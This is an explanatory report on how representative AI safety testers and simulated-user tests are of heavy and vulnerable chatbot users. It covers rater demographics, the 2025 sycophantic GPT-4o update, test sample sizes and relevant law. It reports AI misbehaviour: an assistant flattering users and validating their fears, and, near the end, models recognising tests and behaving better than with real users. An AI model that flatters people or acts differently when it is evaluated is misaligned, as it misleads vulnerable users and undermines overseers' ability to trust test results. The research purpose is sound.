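The table compares two red teams with Americans who use chatbots daily and those who have used them for emotional support. *STAR* (2024) describes a red-teaming project in which American participants spent 3,236 hours attacking models and rating the results. The last two columns are rough estimates that combine Pew's February 2026 rates with approximate population shares (62% White, 17% Hispanic, 12% Black and 6% Asian).

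| | Anthropic's 2022 red team | *STAR* red-teamers and raters | Daily chatbot users | Users seeking emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 82% | 55% | 53% | 45% |
| Black | 9% | 24% | 12% | 19% |
| Hispanic | 1% | 13% | 19% | 23% |
| Asian | 3% | 7% | 12% | 11% |

Anthropic's team was demographically very different from both groups of users. The STAR project's team was much more similar to them and had a higher proportion of Black participants than either group, which shows that developers can recruit a varied team if they try. But both teams had too few Hispanic and Asian members.

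The age gap is just as wide. By the same method, about a quarter of daily users and 40% of those seeking emotional support are under 30. At most a quarter of Anthropic's respondents were under 30, since the youngest were in the 25–34 band. Anthropic's team included no children.

Daily use is a loose definition of heavy use. The table also leaves out income, loneliness and time spent with assistants, the traits that may matter most, because neither project's published breakdown covers them. Time spent with assistants would have meant little for Anthropic's team, because ChatGPT didn't yet exist.

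Demographic data on raters can be hard to collect. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several Asian countries, relied on vendors to find its raters. The researchers got demographic data on the Indian raters from the vendors' records, but for those in Singapore and some in Korea they had to send 107 people a voluntary survey, which only some answered.

### Whether a rater's background changes the verdict

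People often disagree about whether an answer is harmful, even when they have similar training. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and a statistic called kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Clinicians' 74% agreement would give a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.48 if they approved half of all answers, since they would agree 50% of the time by chance. If they approved 80% of answers, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa only about 0.19. Ganguli and colleagues had three people review each of 1,000 attacks and compared their verdicts with the attacker's. Kappa was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the scale to success or failure. So two raters from different ethnic groups may well disagree for reasons unrelated to ethnicity.

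To separate these reasons, researchers need many people to rate the same conversations. The *DICES Dataset* (2023) contains more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 conversations, or about 1,900 for each, from large and diverse groups of raters. Even so, its researchers couldn't fully distinguish sincere differences of belief from carelessness and badly designed questions. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed the data to look for rules that predict what each gender, age, education or ethnic group calls unsafe. It doesn't claim that group membership causes these judgments.

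Newer studies suggest that demographic traits matter mostly in combination with experience and values. In *PluriHarms* (2026), political differences in harm ratings were larger among raters with experience of toxic behaviour online. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which raters' moral values and individual habits predicted their safety ratings better than demographics did. But it found that culture mattered even in datasets not designed to provoke cultural disagreement. Because values are expensive to measure, demographics remain a useful substitute.

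*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), however, found consistency across demographic groups. It asked 550 raters, mostly in the United States and Britain, to choose the better of two actions in a series of scenarios, and how often they favoured actions showing a particular trait was consistent across groups. Groups with equal averages can still disagree about particular scenarios, since two groups could each favour caution in half of them, but in different halves.

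A panel's make-up matters most in close calls. Suppose 40% of White raters and 70% of everyone else consider an answer unsafe. On a panel that is 82% White, like Anthropic's, 45% would call it unsafe and it would pass a majority vote. On a panel that is 53% White, like daily users, 54% would call it unsafe and it would fail. The shift is the change in White raters' share multiplied by the gap between the groups:

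0.29 × 30 points ≈ 9 points

A 10-point gap would produce a shift of only about 3 points, which would rarely change a verdict. The 30-point gap is invented, and the overall consistency among the 550 raters suggests that such large gaps are unusual.

Researchers could use PRISM, a collection of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, to test whether heavy users like more flattering answers than light users do. Participants talked to several models and rated the answers, and *PRISM-X* (2026) notes that they had also reported how they used language models. The groups in Britain and the United States, 300 people each, matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) acknowledges that participants overall were disproportionately young, White and educated.

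Choosing who rates models for children's safety is partly a choice between adults and young people. *CAREBench* (2026) had parents judge whether answers were suitable for adolescents, and specialists reviewed some of the mental health cases. The results could depend on which parents take part, because the poorest parents are more comfortable than richer ones with teenagers getting emotional support from chatbots.

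### The GPT-4o update

Different kinds of testers disagreed about the flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in April 2025. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that followed.

| Check | What it covered | What it found |
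|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat and personality, using fixed sets of prompts | Generally good results |
| Safety tests | Mainly malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No test tracked sycophancy |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought it "slightly off" |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, choices between answers, amount of use | Users seemed to like it |

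OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but testers didn't explicitly flag it during hands-on testing. Some expert testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their concerns against good scores and positive user reactions, and decided to launch.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model's behaviour was a problem. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

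More representative testers would probably not have prevented this. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, just over half the people chose a flattering assistant over the alternatives, so a panel that perfectly matched the public might also have approved the update. The experts who felt uneasy were the least representative people involved. The trial measured whether users liked the model, and people can like an assistant that gives them bad advice.

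User ratings would also miss a rare harm even if every victim complained. Suppose 80% of ratings are normally positive, and a new version harms 0.15% of users, who all switch from thumbs up to thumbs down. Approval would fall to 79.85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, a company would need about 1.1 million ratings of each version:

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 2.8² ÷ 0.0015² ≈ 1,100,000

People harmed by an AI assistant might not complain. In Anthropic's records, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that could weaken their judgement.

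Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to consider an early trial phase for volunteers. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Some of the changes are visible in later work. In October 2025 the company added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, and the GPT-6 Astra card reports results on it for users under 18. The volunteer phase seems less likely to help, because people who volunteer to try unfinished software are probably enthusiasts.

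### How many testers it takes to find a rare harm

Random recruitment is inefficient when few people are affected. If a share p of users is affected, the chance that n randomly chosen testers include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the number of testers must be

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment. At that rate, a random sample of about 2,000 users would have a 95% chance of including at least one such person. The 400 external testers of GPT-5 would have had a 45% chance if they had been a random sample. Signs of attachment aren't the same as harm. If one in ten attached users came to harm, it would take about 20,000 testers to have a 95% chance of including someone who was harmed.

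| Share of recruits affected | Testers for a 95% chance of at least one | Testers for an average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 1,996 | 6,667 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 200 |
| 10% | 29 | 100 |

Recruiting testers by ethnicity alone barely helps a developer include affected people. Suppose a group that makes up 13% of users is twice as likely to be affected as everyone else. A developer that recruited only from that group would still need about 1,100 testers to be fairly sure of including one affected person.

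Recruiting people by their circumstances could include far more who show signs of harm. If a tenth of the companion users a developer recruited showed such signs, as in the donated Character.ai and Replika histories, a group of about 30 would be enough to include at least one. Developers could also invite people near the top of their own usage records, or ask therapists and support groups to pass on an invitation.

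Including affected people in tests is only useful if the tests can detect what happens to them. Someone attached to an assistant may rate it highly even if it is harming them, and a paid 20-minute red-teaming session is very different from confiding in a model every night. Researchers would learn more by following these users for several weeks and measuring their sleep, their friendships and how hard they find it to stop using the assistant.

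There is still a good case for representative testers. When thousands of people's preferences feed into training, they shape how the assistant treats everyone, and a panel of mostly White graduates has no special claim to that influence. Testers also tend to ask about what they know. Someone who has rationed medicine to save money is more likely to ask whether an expired inhaler is safe, and so to catch a wrong answer. And if only vulnerable people tested assistants, developers might make the assistants too cautious to help an accountant who wants a blunt answer about tax.

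### The ethics of recruiting people at risk

One objection to recruiting vulnerable testers is that the test could cause the harm it is meant to detect. Asking a man with a history of delusions to persuade a chatbot that his neighbours are spying on him would be reckless. Consent is also a problem. Someone who depends on an assistant may agree to almost anything to keep using it, and someone behind on rent may take distressing work that a richer person would refuse. It also seems unfair to make the people a product has already hurt do the work of fixing it for everyone else.

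These objections rule out some kinds of testing more clearly than others. People at risk can contribute without attacking a model. Those who have recovered could help write test cases, or mark the point in old conversations where the assistant should have behaved differently. Researchers could also observe people's existing use, with permission, and arrange for a clinician to step in if someone gets worse. Or they could give vulnerable users a version that they expect to be safer than the one those users already have.

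Some safeguards exist for ordinary testers. Anthropic's 2022 team could choose topics within their own tolerance. Reviewers could preview and skip disturbing conversations, and they had a group chat with one another and the researchers. Ganguli and colleagues report that reviewers generally felt few negative emotions. But the well-being survey was optional and the reviewers had chosen the work, so it is weak evidence about how someone with severe depression would cope. CAREBench's researchers warned their raters that the material could include grooming and emotional dependency.

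It is hard to set fair pay, because paying workers too little exploits them and paying too much may tempt them to hide that they are struggling. One answer is to pay them the same amount whether or not they finish the task, so that they don't lose money by stopping.

Vulnerable people who are excluded from tests can still use the product. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the flattering update. If 0.15% of them were already heavily attached to it, about 750,000 such people were using it that week without a consent form or a clinician monitoring them. A trial with 100 of them would have exposed far fewer people to the risk, and researchers could have stopped it the first day they saw harm.

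## Whether the tests themselves resemble heavy use

Developers now test how assistants treat people who are suicidal, emotionally dependent or under 18. But most safety tests cover a single message, and few go beyond one conversation, while the heaviest users talk to an assistant for months. A language model often plays the user, and these simulated users don't behave quite like real people. In a study of customer-service tasks, the simulated users matched speakers of African American English less closely than they matched speakers of standard English.

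### What the tests leave out

| | Heavy use | Published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Companion users' histories averaged 439 messages | Often one message, sometimes a long conversation |
| Contact | Weeks or months | Usually one conversation |
| Topics | Mostly ordinary, with some distress | Chosen to be difficult |
| Language | Over half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English | Seven languages in Anthropic's single-message tests |
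| Age | Includes many children | Six OpenAI tests for under-18s |

One-conversation tests resemble the typical companion user's history fairly well, but not the histories of the few who keep coming back for months. *From Reliance to Overreliance* analysed chats donated by companion users, 63 of whom had usable timestamps. Their histories covered 92 days on average, but the median was 0.1 days, or about two and a half hours. The few long-term users are presumably at more risk of emotional dependence.

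Tests can also make a problem too obvious. Someone attached to ChatGPT probably sends mostly ordinary messages, so the assistant has to notice the occasional worrying one. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra included some less obvious cases, in which no single message reveals that the user may be planning self-harm or violence but the conversation as a whole does. OpenAI also ran the tests with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. This setup resembles prolonged use more closely than most tests do.

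Anthropic's tests cover Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, but not Spanish. Roughly a fifth of the Americans who have sought emotional support from a chatbot are Hispanic. Many of them will write in English, but the tests don't cover those who write in Spanish.

Some tests also leave out children as users. Anthropic allows only adults to use claude.ai, its consumer product, and the examples in its child-safety tests concern people who might abuse a child or defend child marriage. None of the examples involves a 14-year-old who has lied about her age and wants someone to talk to.

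### How a simulated-user test works

For its longer tests, Anthropic has policy specialists describe a user's personality, aims and tactics. An older Claude model then plays that user in conversation with the model being tested. *TEA-Bench* (2026), a test of emotional support, also gives the simulated user a fixed situation and fixed knowledge. Its instructions allow the user to hesitate, disagree or change the subject, depending on how the assistant behaves.

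Researchers who want to know whether an assistant makes a lonely teenager more isolated might describe a 15-year-old boy who changed schools in September and eats lunch alone. He writes short messages and never gives his age, but he mentions his homework and his mum. He wants to hear that he doesn't need other people. To get the assistant to say this, he starts with a chemistry question, brings up lunch in passing, and praises the assistant for understanding him.

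One model reads this description and writes the boy's first message. The assistant answers, the first model writes the boy's next message, and they continue for 20 turns. At turn 8, he complains that nobody at school gets him. At turn 12, he mentions a birthday party but says he would rather stay in and talk. At turn 17, he writes that no one would notice if he disappeared.

A grading model then reads the conversation with a list of questions. Did the assistant notice that he was probably a child? Did it encourage him to go to the party? Did it ask about suicide at turn 17 and suggest someone he could talk to? If the conversation passes only when every reply is appropriate, even an assistant that is nearly always right will get a low score. With a 97.5% chance of a good reply at each turn, and assuming that mistakes are independent, the chance of passing is

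0.975²⁰ ≈ 60%

A real boy might spread the same story over eight weeks and 50 conversations. One evening he says he is too tired for a party, and the assistant reasonably tells him that rest matters. A grader that read each conversation separately could pass all 50, even if he had turned down every invitation since October. To catch this, researchers would have to give the assistant memory of earlier conversations and grade all 50 together.

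### What recent models score

Anthropic's results for suicide and self-harm show how much the length of a test can matter. The table gives the share of single messages each model answered harmlessly and the share of conversations in which it behaved appropriately throughout. Dashes mark a model that isn't available on claude.ai.

| Model | Single messages, API | Conversations, API | Conversations, claude.ai |
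|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3% | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.3% | 58% (±14) | 100% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.7% | 54% (±14) | – |

The two kinds of test use different questions and standards, so the drop from 99% to 60% doesn't measure the effect of length alone. Still, anyone who saw only the single-message scores would think the problem was nearly solved.

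Most of the difference between the API and claude.ai comes from the standing instructions that Anthropic gives Claude in its own product. Other companies build apps on the API, and Anthropic encourages them to add similar protections. How well those apps protect someone who confides in them depends on whether their makers have done so.

Anthropic's specialists also found that Fable 5.1 sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help, though always in replies that directed them towards human support. This could do more harm to someone who has never had a therapist than to someone who is seeing one next week. The scores don't distinguish between these two kinds of user, or between imagined users of different ages, incomes or dialects. The margin of error of 14 points suggests that there were only about 50 conversations, too few to split into subgroups.

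These scores are hard to track over time because the tests change. Anthropic reported 86% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 56% for Opus 4.1 on an earlier version of the tests, so lower scores for the newer models in the table don't mean they are worse than Opus 4.5. The models change quickly too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November.

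OpenAI first reported scores for emotional reliance in October 2025. It said the share of answers that complied with its policy on unhealthy attachment rose from 50.7% in the August version of ChatGPT's default model to 97.6% in the October version. For mental health, the share rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. OpenAI describes these tests as close to a worst case, typically very long conversations that already contain bad answers from earlier models, so the low August scores don't measure how often ChatGPT mishandled ordinary conversations on these topics.

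Starting from a bad conversation is a good way to test whether a model can recover, as it would have to if a user returned to an old chat after an update. It is less useful for finding new problems. OpenAI built its current tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, so a new model could avoid all the old mistakes and still make new ones that the tests don't cover.

GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all six of OpenAI's tests for users under 18, including the one on emotional reliance. OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for under-18s switched on, so the results apply only to teenagers whom ChatGPT recognises as under 18.

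Public benchmarks are more varied. *INTIMA* (2025) has 368 prompts based on Reddit users' accounts of companionship with AI, so its imagined users resemble people who post about their chatbots. *CompanionBench* (2026) tests emotional companionship through interactive conversations in Chinese and English. It criticises single-message tests for missing how a relationship develops, and warns that a grading model may favour models from its own family.

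### Whether simulated users behave like people

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated users with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Participants asked a customer-service assistant built on GPT-4o to do things like change an order. Most groups had about 40 people, each of whom attempted four of 18 tasks. The researchers chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those that simulated users had failed in all five attempts to those they had completed every time. They then calculated

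mismatch = average over levels of |success with real people − success with simulated users|

with each level weighted by the number of attempts. A mismatch of zero would mean that simulated users predicted people's success perfectly at every level.

| Group | Age | Tasks completed | Mismatch, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| | 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
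| | 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American English | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| | 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| | 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Because of how the researchers chose the tasks, simulated users had an average success rate of 50%. Speakers of standard English averaged 50.6%, while speakers of African American English averaged 39.4%. A developer who relied on simulated users would have estimated average performance well for the first group but about 11 points too high for the second.

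The gap in success between the dialects grows with age, from 8 points among people under 35 to 19 points among those aged 55 and over. The size of the 19-point gap is uncertain because the oldest group included only 22 speakers of African American English. The mismatch doesn't clearly grow with age in either dialect group.

Some mismatch would appear even if simulated users were perfect, because five attempts are too few to measure a task's difficulty precisely. But this imprecision affects every group, so it can't easily explain the difference between dialects. The lower success rate also doesn't prove that the assistant treated anyone unfairly. When Seshadri and colleagues examined a sample of failed conversations, they attributed 62% of the failures with real people to the user alone, compared with 40% of those with simulated users. Real people misunderstand instructions and leave things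 out, and an assistant has to cope with that to work well.

The tests used shopping tasks, so they provide only indirect evidence about lonely or suicidal users. Differences in how people express themselves could matter more in a long conversation about a divorce than in a request to return a lamp.

Simulated users were also more polite, using expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators were too cooperative, too alike, and rarely frustrated in a realistic way.

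Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. An overly polite simulated user could also distort the results, because an assistant that recognises the test may behave better than it would with a real teenager.

How users react when an assistant disagrees with them matters most for sycophancy. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Huang then had simulated users write the next message and compared it with the one the real user had written. The table shows how often simulated and real users disputed the assistant's answer.

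| User | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |

People pushed back more when the assistant disagreed with them. Luna pushed back mainly when it considered the assistant wrong, even if the assistant agreed with the belief Luna was supposed to hold. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant partly agreed. The real user repeated the argument, but Luna explained why the argument was mistaken.

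A man who believes his neighbours are spying on him seldom talks himself out of it halfway through a conversation. If a simulated man does, a test of delusions could be far too easy, because the assistant can pass without ever having to disagree with him.

The exact percentages are uncertain because the data on real users are observational and a language model classified their reactions. The Claude simulators also came closer to people in how much their reactions depended on disagreement, though Opus disputed answers about twice as often overall. Developers therefore need to check each simulator separately. Giving Luna examples of real users' replies didn't help. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, made it more realistic, but it still disputed most challenges it considered wrong.

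Simulated dialect might be easier to improve. In a pilot study, *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) specified how often a simulated user should use particular features of speech, instead of giving the model only a label. Most models then followed the intended style more closely, though they didn't necessarily sound natural.

### Alternatives and their costs

Long trials with consenting users would measure what happens to people, but they are slow. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after 69 days, so a three-month trial started on its release date would have ended after its successor came out. Such trials are better suited to features that outlast a model, such as memory or reminders to take a break. They also need to recruit vulnerable people, which raises ethical problems.

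Monitoring after release covers the full range of real users, and OpenAI uses it to estimate how common these risks are and whether they change. But it detects problems only after people have been exposed to them, and it involves running a classifier on users' most private conversations. The cases are also rare, which OpenAI acknowledges makes them hard to count accurately.

Companies could also report results by group, whether from tests or from monitoring. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups with rates p₁ and p₂, they would need about this many cases in each:

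n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If an assistant behaves appropriately with 70% of simulated adults and 60% of simulated teenagers, a test needs about 350 conversations per group to detect the difference. Running a few hundred more conversations is cheap for an AI company. Making the simulated teenagers realistic is harder, and if they aren't, the test would measure how the assistant treats a stereotype.

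Monitoring avoids stereotypes but needs more users. If 0.15% of one group and 0.30% of another showed signs of emotional attachment, a company would need about 16,000 users from each group to detect the difference reliably. To compare users by income or ethnicity, OpenAI would have to ask them, and those who answered might differ from those who refused.

Age prediction is meant to identify children from how they use an assistant, so that companies can treat them differently. OpenAI already applies stricter rules to users it knows or predicts to be under 18, including a ban on romantic role play. Suppose 10% of a million users are children, and the system identifies 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for children. It would identify 90,000 children, miss 10,000, and restrict 45,000 adults. Those adults might have to prove their age to get the normal version back, which would reduce their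 privacy. The system could also make more mistakes with some dialects or among people with less schooling, so companies should check its errors by group.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, the EU code of practice for general-purpose models and California's companion chatbot law are all relevant to these harms, but none specifically requires developers to test whether an assistant harms poorer people, ethnic minorities or heavy users more than others.

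The AI Act comes closest to naming the groups at risk. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, where this seriously distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The act's introductory text gives people in extreme poverty and ethnic minorities as examples, but the ban doesn't list loneliness. It covers a system's effects as well as its purpose, so a company couldn't defend itself just by showing that it meant no harm. But it would be hard to prove that an assistant exploited someone's poverty rather than merely gave a poor person bad advice.

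The code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most advanced models for large-scale risks, including harmful manipulation. The code doesn't require separate results by age or income. In September 2026, Anthropic included the code among the rules its compliance framework covers.

California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026 and requires operators to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That count won't show whether a chatbot made anyone more dependent, or which groups its users came from. The reminders are compulsory only for users the operator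 knows to be minors, so an operator that learns less about its users' ages has to remind fewer of them.
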